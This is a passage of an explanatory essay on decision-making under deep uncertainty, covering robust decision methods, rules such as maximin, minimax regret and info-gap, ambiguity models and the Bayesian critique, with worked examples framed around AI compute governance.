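# Robust decision-making under deep uncertainty, and the choice between hedging and insuring in AI compute policy

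## What deep uncertainty is and why it changes policy analysis

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for choices whose consequences nobody can reliably forecast. Its methods help people choose a policy when their advisers disagree about how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or what counts as a good result. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed many of these methods, and planners used them early on in climate policy and water supply.

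Governments face such a choice when they decide what rules to place on the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) developers use, while credible experts disagree by decades about when very capable systems will arrive. A strict rule today may hold back useful work without any benefit if such systems are forty years off, but a government that waits for proof may act too late if they are three years off. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI regulation as a case of deep uncertainty for much the same reason, since the chance to intervene effectively may have passed by the time anyone properly understands what the systems can do.

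### Compute and the measures that act on it

"Compute" is short for computing power. In AI it comes from specialised chips, often thousands of them linked in a data centre, which train a system and then run it. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips carry out. Developers also need data and algorithms, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the input a government can most easily act on. It is detectable because large-scale training takes a big data centre and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a supplier can withhold a physical chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. It is quantifiable, so a regulator can write a rule in numbers and check it. Its supply chain is also concentrated.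 A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a government has few companies to deal with.

Some compute measures give governments visibility, such as requiring developers and cloud companies to report how much compute they use for training, or creating an international registry of chips. Others change who gets compute, by subsidising access for researchers outside the large technology firms or restricting chip exports to a rival country. A third group enforces rules, by physically limiting how many chips can work together or requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues, five of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote, disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable, and they acknowledge the weaknesses. Better algorithms and chips make any fixed limit less restrictive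 over time. Some narrow systems could be dangerous while needing little compute. Restricted firms and states have strong reasons to evade the rules, and monitoring can expose private or commercial information and concentrate power in whoever does it. How much each weakness matters depends on how AI develops, which experts disagree about.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are spread over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is close to unique. This matters in practice because insurers can pool risks whose odds are known. An insurer with ten thousand houses cannot tell which of them will burn, but it has a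 good idea how many will. Knight therefore held that a measurable uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". The arrival of very capable AI has no such record of past cases from which to estimate the odds.

Knight added that the distinction between risk and uncertainty hardly matters to a person facing a single decision, who tends to turn an opinion into odds and act on them as on any others. This qualification still divides the field. Modern decision analysts similarly turn opinions into odds when they ask experts for subjective probabilities. This is a reasonable way for one person to reach a decision, but it helps much less in a legislature whose members hold different opinions and would each supply different odds.

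Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, wrote their definition with that second situation in mind. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another;
- the probability distributions of the key variables in those models;
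- how to value the possible outcomes.

Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's category of uncertainty. It covers the structure of the problem and people's values as well as the probabilities, and it arises when people disagree about these things as well as when they don't know them.

The quarrel over *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, was a dispute about models. The study's computer model set exponential growth against fixed natural limits, with delayed and distorted warnings, and tended to end in collapse. Economists replied that the model left out prices, which rise as a resource runs short and push people to use less of it or find a substitute. Better measurements of the inputs could not have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about which relationships belonged in the model. Compute policy involves a similar disagreement about how compute turns into ability.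 As Kolt and colleagues explain, a standard measure of training error falls in a regular way as developers add compute, but the specific abilities a model gains are hard to predict and can appear suddenly. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had managed 2 per cent and which the mathematician Terence Tao had expected to resist AI for several years. Two officials who disagree about how compute turns into ability will expect different results from the same limit on compute.

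Some disputes about probabilities are easier to settle than others. Lempert and colleagues accept that climate scientists might agree on a probability distribution for a physical quantity, such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, and convince any reasonable person of it. They see no prospect of similar agreement on the probability that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. The arrival date of very capable AI looks more like the second case, because it also depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

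People who share a forecast can still disagree because their values differ. One official may mainly fear an accident with a powerful AI system, while another may mainly fear a state that can switch off any large computer in the country. They would rate the same outcome differently even if both were certain it would happen. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, counts this as a normative component of deep uncertainty, and better forecasts will not remove it.

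### Predict, then act

Most quantitative policy advice follows an order that Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". Analysts list the available policies, predict the results of each, and value those results. They then recommend the policy with the highest average value, weighted by likelihood. If p(f) is the probability of a future f, and u(a, f) is the value of policy a's results in that future, this is the policy with the largest Σ p(f) × u(a, f), summed over all futures. The critics at RAND grant that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold, and that it has a good record in fields such as finance and engineering. But it runs into trouble when people dispute the probabilities p(f) or the model that produces the values u(a, f).

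One result is deadlock. Participants argue over projections instead of solutions, as Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) put it in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. They have an incentive to keep doing so because everyone can see which assumptions favour which policy, and the evidence allows a wide range of them. Each side therefore picks the probabilities that suit the position it already holds. In a debate over a compute limit, opponents have reason to argue that dangerous systems are far away and supporters that they are close, and neither side can be shown wrong in time for the vote.

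The opposite failure is overconfidence, where the parties agree on a forecast, the forecast is wrong, and the plan fails. A dispute over terrorism insurance in the United States shows how much can depend on one assumption. Insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2002 Congress passed an act that guaranteed them compensation for very large losses if they offered the coverage again. When Congress debated renewing the act in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had no way to represent uncertainty about what a future Congress would do for uninsured property owners after a big attack, so they assumed it would pay those owners nothing.

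RAND analysts ran a model of the same question through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters. The answer depended most on two of them, the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to cover. The official estimate was weak because at almost any share other than zero, the agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion, that renewal saved taxpayers money. Congress did renew the act, and Lempert and colleagues credit their own analysis with a significant part in the debate.

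More elaborate forecasting does not reliably solve this problem. Popper describes modellers who respond to doubt by adding detail, splitting Ukraine's harvest into wheat, rye and buckwheat and then into climate zones, in the hope of making the model more accurate. As the model grows, fewer people understand it, and they lose track of its early simplifying assumptions. Its users also feel more in control than they are. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on predictions can undermine trust under deep uncertainty, when both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised.

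### Starting from the policy

Analysts can instead work backwards from a proposed policy. They look for futures in which it fails, then for changes that would make it fail in fewer of them. Popper describes this as a shift from agreeing on assumptions to agreeing on decisions. People who will never agree on a forecast may still accept the same course of action for different reasons.

Suppose a traveller has 90 minutes to get to the airport before check-in closes. Driving takes 40 minutes on a clear road and 150 if there has been an accident. The train takes 70 minutes in either case. A *future* is one complete set of assumptions about everything she does not control, which here is the state of the road. A *policy* is what she chooses, car or train, and an *outcome* is the result of that choice in a given future, such as a missed flight. The car is the best policy in the most likely future,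 a clear road, but she will miss check-in if there has been an accident. The train is 30 minutes slower than the car on a clear road, but it gets her there on time in both futures. This makes it the *robust* policy, meaning one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, compared with the alternatives.

She can make that choice without first settling the odds of an accident, and use probability only at the end, as a check. Suppose she would count a missed flight as ten hours lost. The car saves her 30 minutes if the road is clear and loses her 600 if it is not, so on average it is the better choice only if the chance of an accident is below 30/630, or just under 5 per cent. Her companion may think the chance is 10 per cent, or 40 per cent, and still agree to take the train. They need to argue about the odds only if one of them believes the chance is below that threshold. Lempert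 and colleagues recommend the same test for public policy, which is to ask what one would have to believe to choose one option over another.

Robust Decision Making (RDM) does this with computer models and hundreds or thousands of futures. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water provider in Southern California, drew up a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND analysts used RDM to test the plan in 200 futures. In about 120 of them it cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate, counting the cost of shortages. The analysts chose the futures to cover a range of assumptions and did not weight them by likelihood, so this result does not mean the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failure. They then looked for what the bad futures had in common and found three conditions that did harm only in combination: a fall in rainfall of 10 per cent or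 more, a drop of at least 3 per cent in the rain that soaks through to the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than the agency had expected.

The managers no longer needed a climate forecast that everyone believed, only a view on what to do if those three things happened together. Reviewing the gap between supply and demand every five years, and correcting course when it grew too large, cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to about 30 without changing the near-term projects. According to Lempert and colleagues, the agency won support for a revised plan even among ratepayers who doubted climate change. *Agreeing on robust decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, applies the argument to investment planning, where deep uncertainty casts doubt on every supposedly optimal solution.

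Working in this order has its own weaknesses. The result depends on which futures the analysts thought to include. If they add a rail strike to the traveller's futures, for example, the train looks less safe. Lempert and colleagues regard too narrow a set as the most serious source of error. They advise analysts to err on the side of including far-fetched futures, then examine any that strongly affect the result and remove those that prove implausible. That is sensible, but it reintroduces judgements about likelihood, and the parties may disagree about what is plausible just as they did about the forecast. Robustness is also only relative, and Popper notes that the best available policy may still have disagreeable results. A robust choice can also mean giving something up, as the traveller gives up half an hour if the road is clear. It is easy to judge whether that is worthwhile to catch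 the flight in the other future, but much harder when the policy would slow medical research for years and the people who bear the delay are not the people who would be protected.

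## Decision rules that need no agreed probabilities

The traveller on her way to the airport had an option that was good enough in both futures. Governments often find that every policy they can think of does badly in some future, so they need a way to compare these failures. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for people who cannot agree on the odds. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of probabilities instead of the single set used in ordinary analysis. Applying different rules to the same table of costs can lead to different policies, so governments also need to justify their choice of rule.

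### Five rules and one dike

Suppose a coastal town must choose between no dike, a low dike and a high dike before anyone knows how far the sea will rise. The table gives each option's total cost, construction plus flood damage, in millions of dollars. The last three columns give quantities that different rules compare.

| Option | Low rise | Middle rise | High rise | Worst cost | Largest regret | Average cost |
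|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dike | 0 | 40 | 150 | 150 | 90 | 63.3 |
| Low dike | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 46.7 |
| High dike | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each option by its worst result. If c(a, f) is the cost of option a in future f, the town finds the maximum of c(a, f) over all futures for each option, then picks the option with the smallest maximum. Economists call the rule *maximin* when the figures are benefits, because it maximises the minimum, and *minimax* when they are costs. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes Wald's view from 1950 that the rule is generally reasonable when a probability distribution "does not exist or is unknown". Under this rule the town chooses the high dike, whose worst cost is 60. Because the rule ignores everything except the worst case, the town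 would still pay 60 in every future even if a new design cost 1 in the low and middle futures and 61 in the high one, only a million more than the dike.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz softened this in 1951 by giving some weight to the best case. With a weight w between 0 and 1 on the worst case, the town picks the option with the smallest value of w × (worst cost) + (1 − w) × (best cost). The scores are 150w for no dike, 20 + 80w for the low dike and 60 for the high dike. Building no dike is best when w is below 0.286, the low dike is best from there up to 0.5, and the high dike is best above 0.5. The weight measures pessimism, and people who disagree about the odds may well disagree about that too. The formula also leaves out the middle future, so the low dike's score would stay the same if its cost under a middle rise went up from 20 to 99.

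Leonard Savage's rule, also from 1951, uses *regret*, which is how much more an option costs in a given future than the best option for that future, or c(a, f) minus the smallest cost on the list for f. The smallest costs are 0 under a low rise, 20 under a middle rise and 60 under a high one. Subtracting these gives regrets, in that order, of 0, 20 and 90 for no dike, 20, 0 and 40 for the low dike, and 60, 40 and 0 for the high dike. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the low dike. The high dike loses because the town would have wasted 60 million if the sea barely rose, which Wald's rule does not take into account.

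A much older rule, dating back to Laplace, gives each of n futures the weight 1/n and picks the option with the lowest average cost. This too favours the low dike. But equal weights are still probabilities, and they depend on how the analyst divides up the futures. If she splits the high rise into three cases with identical costs, the low dike's average rises to 68 and the rule favours the high dike. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, make the same point about global warming. Someone who assigns a 50 per cent chance to warming of at least 4 degrees, because it either happens or it does not, could use the same reasoning to assign 50 per cent to at least 5 degrees, but she cannot generally hold both views. They conclude that in most real problems we know too much to treat the possibilities as symmetric and too little to single out one probability distribution.

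The last of the five rules is to settle for an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations decide, called this *satisficing*. The town can score each option by the share of futures in which its cost stays at or below a threshold t. If t is 50 million, the most the town can afford, no dike and the low dike each pass in two futures out of three, and the high dike passes in none. The rule ranks the first two equally, even though the low dike costs 50 million less under a high rise.

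### How the lists and thresholds affect the answer

Suppose a consultant now adds a fourth option, which is to move the town's seafront district inland under a national scheme that refunds most of the bill if the sea rises a long way. Moving would cost 120 under a low rise, 110 under a middle rise and 30 under a high one. Its largest regret is 120, but it lowers the best achievable cost under a high rise from 60 to 30, so every other option's regret in that future goes up by 30. The largest regrets are now 120 for no dike, 70 for the low dike and 60 for the high dike. The minimax regret choice has switched from the low dike to the high dike because of an option the town will not choose.

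The regret rule violates what decision theorists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. The town has learned nothing new about the sea or either dike, though a supporter of regret can reply that the fourth option is relevant because it shows that the town could have got through a high rise for only 30 million. An official who prefers the high dike can also exploit the violation by adding an option that won't be chosen but makes the rule select the high dike. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that people can game regret-based rules in this way.

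That trick doesn't work on Wald's rule, because each option's worst cost depends only on its own row of the table. Like the traveller's choice, however, the rule's result depends on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds an extreme rise that washes over both dikes and does 200 million of damage whatever the town builds. The worst costs, including construction, become 200 for no dike, 220 for the low dike and 260 for the high dike, so the rule now selects building nothing. The largest regrets stay at 90, 40 and 60, so minimax regret still selects the low dike. Its choice doesn't change here because regret excludes damage that nobody could have prevented. Adding a future can change its choice in other cases, though, and Anderson and Zachary's criticism covers all the minimax rules. They argue that in many cases planners who use one avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities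 only by choosing a very small number of scenarios just as arbitrarily.

Satisficing is sensitive to the threshold. The high dike fails in every future at 50 million and comes last, but at 60 million it passes in every future and comes first. The other two options pass in two out of three futures at either threshold. This sensitivity is acceptable if 60 million is a firm limit, such as the most the town can borrow. If the council just picked a round number, the choice of dike depends on a figure nobody thought hard about. Robust Decision Making also counts failures against a threshold, so it has the same problem on a larger scale. An analyst can at least report how the ranking changes as the threshold moves.

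### Info-gap and the dispute over its starting point

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a rule that combines a threshold with a best estimate. He called it info-gap decision theory, after the gap between what people know and what they would need to know. The planner starts from an estimate x₀ of the uncertain quantity and a cost t that she must not exceed. She asks how wrong the estimate could be before each option fails. The robustness of option a is the largest distance h for which the cost c(a, x) ≤ t at every value x within h of x₀. She picks the option with the largest h.

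To apply this to the dike, suppose the three futures are rises of 20, 60 and 100 centimetres, costs change linearly between them, and 60 centimetres is the best estimate. If the town can afford 50 million, the low dike stays within budget until the rise is 15 centimetres above the estimate. Having no dike goes over budget less than 4 centimetres above the estimate, and the high dike is over budget even at the estimate, so the low dike is the most robust. With a budget of 60 million, the high dike is the most robust because it is affordable at every rise in the table.

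Moshe Sniedovich, an Australian specialist in the mathematics of decisions, makes two criticisms of the theory. The first is that it is not new. The planner maximises a quantity subject to a condition that must hold in the worst case within a set, and Sniedovich shows that this can be rewritten as an instance of Wald's maximin. The quantity also closely resembles the *stability radius*, control engineers' term for the smallest disturbance that would upset a system. The second, more damaging criticism is that Ben-Haim offers the theory for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess, yet the analysis works outwards from that estimate and stops at the first failure. The low dike's margin of 15 centimetres gives no information about how it would perform if the sea rose 35 centimetres more than expected.

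Ben-Haim answers that maximin requires the planner to know the worst case, whereas info-gap does not, because its sets around the estimate can grow without limit. He adds that a planner who aims to meet a requirement may choose differently from one who aims for the least bad worst case. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, since a model can be a maximin problem without anyone specifying a worst case for the world as a whole. Ben-Haim's point about aims is fair, but it doesn't remove the dependence on x₀. An option that fails in a small set of futures near the estimate and does well everywhere else gets a low score, while one that does well only near the estimate can get a high score. Info-gap therefore suits a planner who trusts her estimate and wants a safety margin around it, but it is a poor fit for a dispute in which each side starts from a different estimate.

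### Manski's case for minimax regret

Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, has done more than anyone to bring minimax regret into the study of public policy. He works on cases where the data can only narrow a policy's effect to a range. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field, theorists of policy choice have used minimax more than any other approach since a 2004 paper by Manski, and they usually apply it to regret.

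A health service has an established treatment that cures 50 per cent of patients. The evidence on a new treatment shows only that it cures between 30 and 80 per cent. Under maximin, the service keeps the old treatment because 50 per cent is better than the new treatment's worst case of 30. It would do the same if the new treatment might cure 99 per cent, as long as the lower limit stayed below 50. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) proves that a maximin planner keeps a status quo policy of known value "regardless of the empirical evidence" when the worst case for an uncertain replacement is below that value.

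Minimax regret lets the evidence affect the choice. If the service keeps the old treatment and the new one turns out to cure 80 per cent, it loses 30 percentage points. If it switches and the new one cures only 30 per cent, it loses 20. The larger possible loss comes from keeping the old treatment, so the service switches. *Using Ordinal Voting* also shows that in this situation the rule gives the same answer as an average taken at the midpoint of the range, here 55 per cent. A planner whose best guess is the midpoint would therefore agree with a colleague who is unwilling to use probabilities.

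The service can do better if it is free to divide its patients. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits on each treatment's success, with A the old treatment and B the new one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports Manski's result from 2009 that minimax regret gives treatment B to the fraction

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

of the population. In the example this is 30/(30 + 20), or 60 per cent. If the new treatment cures 80 per cent, the service loses 30 points on the 40 per cent of patients who did not get it, an average of 12. If it cures 30 per cent, the service loses 20 points on the 60 per cent who did, which is also 12. The most it can regret has fallen from 20 points to 12. *Coping with Inductive Risk* describes this as balancing two errors, choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better. *Identification and Statistical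 Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula. If the largest possible losses from the two errors are M_a and M_b, splitting in the right proportion brings the maximum regret down to M_a × M_b / (M_a + M_b), which is always less than either loss alone.

The best argument for minimax regret in policy is that it justifies dividing patients between treatments, which maximin never recommends in this example and ordinary averaging recommends only when there is a tie. Dividing patients also lets the service find out which treatment works. But it is only possible where people can receive different treatments. A town, for example, cannot get 60 per cent of the protection by building 60 per cent of a dike along its seafront. Some people will also object to giving similar patients different care.

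*Producing Policy Recommendations* concedes that regret is harder to explain to a minister than cost, and suggests interpreting worst-case regret as the largest compensation a policymaker might have to pay for not having picked the best policy. The review also points out that most of this work assumes the population behind the data matches the one the policy will apply to. That is reasonable for an established medical condition but doubtful for a technology that is still changing, where the past may be a poor guide to the next decade. Manski has also applied the approach to less settled problems. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) cites his 2022 climate policy study with DeCanio and Sanstad, which applies minimax regret where both the climate model and the weight on future generations are in dispute.

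### Ellsberg's urns and sets of probabilities

People can accept a range of probabilities, which is a middle position between a single probability and none. Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961 are the usual starting point. Gilboa and Schmeidler present one with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A bet on the right colour pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on in either urn, but many prefer to bet on urn A.

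No single probability can explain this. A person who would rather bet on black from urn A than on black from urn B must think that fewer than half the balls in urn B are black. But then more than half are red, so she should prefer a bet on red from urn B to any bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that she has too little information to settle on one distribution for urn B, so she considers several and judges each bet by the least favourable. If she thinks any mix is possible, a bet on either colour in urn B is worth nothing in the worst case, while a bet on urn A is worth $50 on average.

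Their rule, *maxmin expected utility*, applies this to any decision. If C is a set of probability distributions P, and u(a, f) is again the value of option a in future f, the decision-maker picks the option with the largest value of

min over P in C of Σ P(f) × u(a, f).

The rule reduces to expected value when C contains only one distribution, and to Wald's maximin when C contains every possible distribution. They derived it from conditions on a person's preferences, two of which are the most important. First, if she prefers one bet to another, she must still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same certain payoff. Second, if she finds two bets equally good, she must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, betting half on red and half on black in urn B gives an even chance whatever the urn's proportions of red and black, so mixing the bets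 removes the uncertainty about the odds.

Suppose experts on the dike put the chance of a high rise anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent and split the remainder equally between low and middle. The expected cost then ranges from 33 to 98 with no dike and from 28 to 68 with the low dike, and stays at 60 with the high dike. Maxmin expected utility picks the high dike because its worst expected cost is the lowest of the three. If the experts' range had ended at 45 per cent, the low dike's worst expected cost would have been 56, and the rule would have picked it instead. Hurwicz's weights can also be applied to the worst and best expected costs, which favours the low dike unless the weight on the worst exceeds 0.8.

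Gilboa and Marinacci warn that the set C mixes information with taste. A wide set may mean that someone knows little, or that she is very cautious about what she does not know. Nehring (2016) goes further and argues that a mathematical result of this type only redescribes behaviour compactly, so it cannot establish what lies behind the choices. The difference matters in a policy dispute because more evidence might persuade an official who lacks information but would do less to persuade one who is cautious.

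Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their decision-maker also assigns a weight μ(P) to each distribution, to express how plausible she finds it, and picks the option with the largest value of

Σ μ(P) × φ( Σ P(f) × u(a, f) ).

The inner sum is the expected value under one distribution. The function φ expresses her attitude to not knowing which distribution is right. If it curves downwards, she dislikes options whose expected value varies a lot between distributions. Suppose the town gives equal weight to the two extreme experts, at 10 and 60 per cent. If φ is a straight line, only the average matters, and the low dike is the better choice because its average cost is 48 million, against 60 million for the high dike. Gilboa and Marinacci discuss the form φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), in which a larger α means a stronger dislike.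 If value is minus the cost in millions, the better choice switches from the low dike to the high dike when α reaches about 0.08. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin expected utility.

The smooth model is less extreme than maxmin and easier to work with mathematically, but it requires the weights μ, which Gilboa and Marinacci describe as demanding to specify. People who cannot agree on the probability of a high rise have little reason to agree on how much weight to give each expert's probability.

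### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians reject this whole approach. They think a rational person always acts on a single set of probabilities, however thin her evidence, and revises them by Bayes's rule as she learns more. Savage himself gave this position its most influential defence in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few plausible conditions behaves as if she were maximising expected value under one set of probabilities. The crucial condition is his *sure-thing principle*. If two options give the same result in some futures, those futures should not affect the choice between them.

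Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $10 on black to one that pays $10 on red, because they know the odds on black. They also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls are red or yellow. But the second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize for yellow added to both, so making both choices violates the sure-thing principle.

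Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that such choices look sensible only when people decide just once. The following trades, which add a fee to an example from their exchange with the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, illustrate the problem. Anna uses maxmin expected utility and starts with a free bet on "black or yellow". The least favourable mix has no yellow balls, so she values the bet at $3.33. She pays $1 to swap it for "red or yellow", which is worth $6.67 whatever the mix. She then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the chance that it is red could be anything from zero to two-thirds, so her new bet might be worthless. The old bet on black now has at least a one-in-three chance of winning, so she pays another $1 to swap back.

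Anna ends up with $9 if the ball is yellow, $8 if it is black and a loss of $2 if it is red. If she had never traded, she would have had $10 if it was yellow or black and nothing if it was red. She has done worse in every case, so decision theorists would say she chose a *dominated* plan. A Bayesian could not make this mistake. If she paid for the first swap, she must have thought red more likely than black, and hearing that the ball is not yellow would give her no reason to change her mind.

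In his reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi agrees that Anna is irrational, but he blames her failure to look ahead. If she had foreseen the second swap, she would have turned down the first. But if Anna does look ahead, and is offered the better bet with a chance to change it later, she would prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow, because the news would lead her to switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it absurd to refuse free information, but Siniscalchi regards it as a reasonable trade-off between the value of information and the value of committing to a plan.

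His title refers to three things people want: complete freedom in their attitude to unknown odds, plans that they still want to carry out when the time comes, and choices that depend only on what can still happen. He holds that nobody can have all three in full. One school keeps the first two and lets past events count, so Anna sticks to "red or yellow" because that was her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people who choose this way can let money they have already spent affect their decisions, and Siniscalchi shares some of their discomfort. Another school limits which sets of probabilities a person may hold. Hill (2020) argues that economists have stated the requirement of consistency over time wrongly, and that the conflict disappears under a better version.

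Learning raises a related difficulty. Gilboa and Marinacci compare each distribution in a set to an expert. When news arrives, the decision-maker can let every expert update and keep listening to all of them, including those whose forecasts have failed badly, or she can keep only the experts who gave the news the highest probability. Both options seem extreme, and in 2011 Gilboa and Marinacci knew of no compromise with a foundation in axioms. Bayes's rule automatically reduces the weight on each expert in proportion to her mistakes. This is a serious point in the Bayesians' favour for a government that means to revise its policy as evidence comes in.

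The Bayesian position also has a gap, because Savage's conditions imply that a person should have probabilities but do not determine which ones. Gilboa and Marinacci looked up the ten-year risk of heart disease for an imaginary 70-year-old smoker on five medical websites and got answers ranging from 25 to 53 per cent. They argue that other people should come to share someone's number if she has good reasons for it, and that it is odd to call her irrational for not relying on a number she picked arbitrarily. They think admitting ignorance is more rational than pretending to know, including for central bankers and leaders deciding on military action.

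The charge of inconsistency over time also weakens some rules less than others. Al-Najjar and Weinstein direct it at theories that treat a dislike of unknown odds as a rational taste. They expressly exclude minimax regret, and they also exclude an approach by the economist Truman Bewley that lets people leave some options unranked. Bewley's approach suits a group whose members each hold a firm but different probability. It ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice that passes this test objectively rational and one that rests on the maxmin rule subjectively rational.

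The experts' estimates of the chance of a high rise range from 10 to 60 per cent, and all of them prefer the low dike to no dike. They disagree about whether to build the low dike or the high one, because the low dike costs less only if the chance of a high rise is below 50 per cent. One way to settle the choice is to keep the current plan until every expert prefers another. A town with no dike would then build the low one and stop there, while a town with the same costs and experts that had already approved the high dike would go ahead with it. Gilboa and Marinacci think this rule may describe how organisations behave, but they add that many theorists consider it less than rational.

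## How Robust Decision Making tests policies against many futures

The coastal town's problem fit in a table with three futures, but a real plan usually depends on dozens of uncertain quantities, which have too many combinations to work through by hand. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), analysts use a computer to do this. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) divides the procedure into five steps: framing the decision, running policies across many futures, finding where they are vulnerable, comparing trade-offs, and adding new futures and policies. In practice, people move back and forth between these steps because a result often changes how they see the question.

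### Using a model that cannot predict

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force set off on a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and there was plenty of time for analysis. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models were meant to provide insight. The sceptics wondered what use insight was from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

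Lempert thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them. Steven Bankes, also at RAND, set out the reasoning in 1993 by distinguishing two kinds of model. A *consolidative* model combines all the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real system. Researchers use an *exploratory* model to see what follows from different sets of assumptions, without treating any set as correct. A single run proves very little, but thousands of runs may show that a plan fails whenever two particular conditions coincide. A planner can use that fact even if she has no idea how likely the conditions are.

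RAND had already applied a similar idea without computers. After the Cold War, its analysts helped the US Army identify the "load-bearing" assumptions in its written plans, those that would make a plan fail if they were wrong. RDM automates this search and extends it to combinations of assumptions, which people find much harder to spot.

### Framing the decision

The analysts first agree with the people involved on what belongs in the problem, and sort these elements into four lists known as XLRM. X stands for external uncertainties, which are outside the decision-makers' control, and L for the policy levers they control. R stands for the relationships that connect X and L to results, usually a computer model. M stands for the measures of performance people will use to judge those results.

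The table shows how two studies filled in the lists. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, in one of the first applications of the approach. The other study, from 2012, dealt with water in the Colorado River Basin.

| List | Carbon policy | Colorado River |
|---|---|---|
| X: external uncertainties | 30 quantities, including how fast clean technology gets cheaper and how much damage climate change does | River flow, demand for water, how the reservoirs operate |
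| L: policy levers | A carbon tax and a subsidy for low-carbon technology | Conservation, wastewater reuse, desalination and other projects |
| R: relationships | A simulation of producers choosing energy technologies, linked to a simple model of economic growth | A month-by-month simulation of the river and 12 reservoirs |
| M: measures of performance | World economic output and emissions in mid-century | Flow from the upper to the lower basin, and the water level in Lake Mead |

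The right list for an item is not always obvious. The Colorado analysts treated the operation of the reservoirs as part of the future, although the federal government runs the biggest dams. In its 2026 analysis of the same river, the government treated the operating rules as the policy to choose. If analysts put a lever under X, it will never appear among the solutions, however many futures they run.

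A lever can also be a rule for changing a policy over time. In the carbon study, the tax rose by a fixed percentage each year, but no faster than the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. It fell back to its starting level in a recession, a rule the analysts included because they thought a real government would give in to political pressure. The subsidy ended once the technology reached a set share of the market, or if it had not reached a smaller share after a certain number of years.

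### Sampling the futures and running the policies

Even a short list of uncertainties produces too many futures to test. Ten quantities with five possible values each make 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Analysts therefore take a sample, often using *Latin hypercube sampling* to spread it evenly. To get 1,000 futures, they divide each quantity's range into 1,000 equal slices and draw one value from each slice. They then combine the values at random, using each value once, so that every future has one value for each quantity. A purely random sample of the same size would leave gaps in some ranges and bunch up in others.

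The method spreads out the values of each quantity separately, so it does not guarantee that every combination appears. Splitting each of the ten ranges into a low half and a high half gives 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 futures averages about one per combination. A plan that fails only when all ten quantities are high might therefore pass the test because the sample included no such future.

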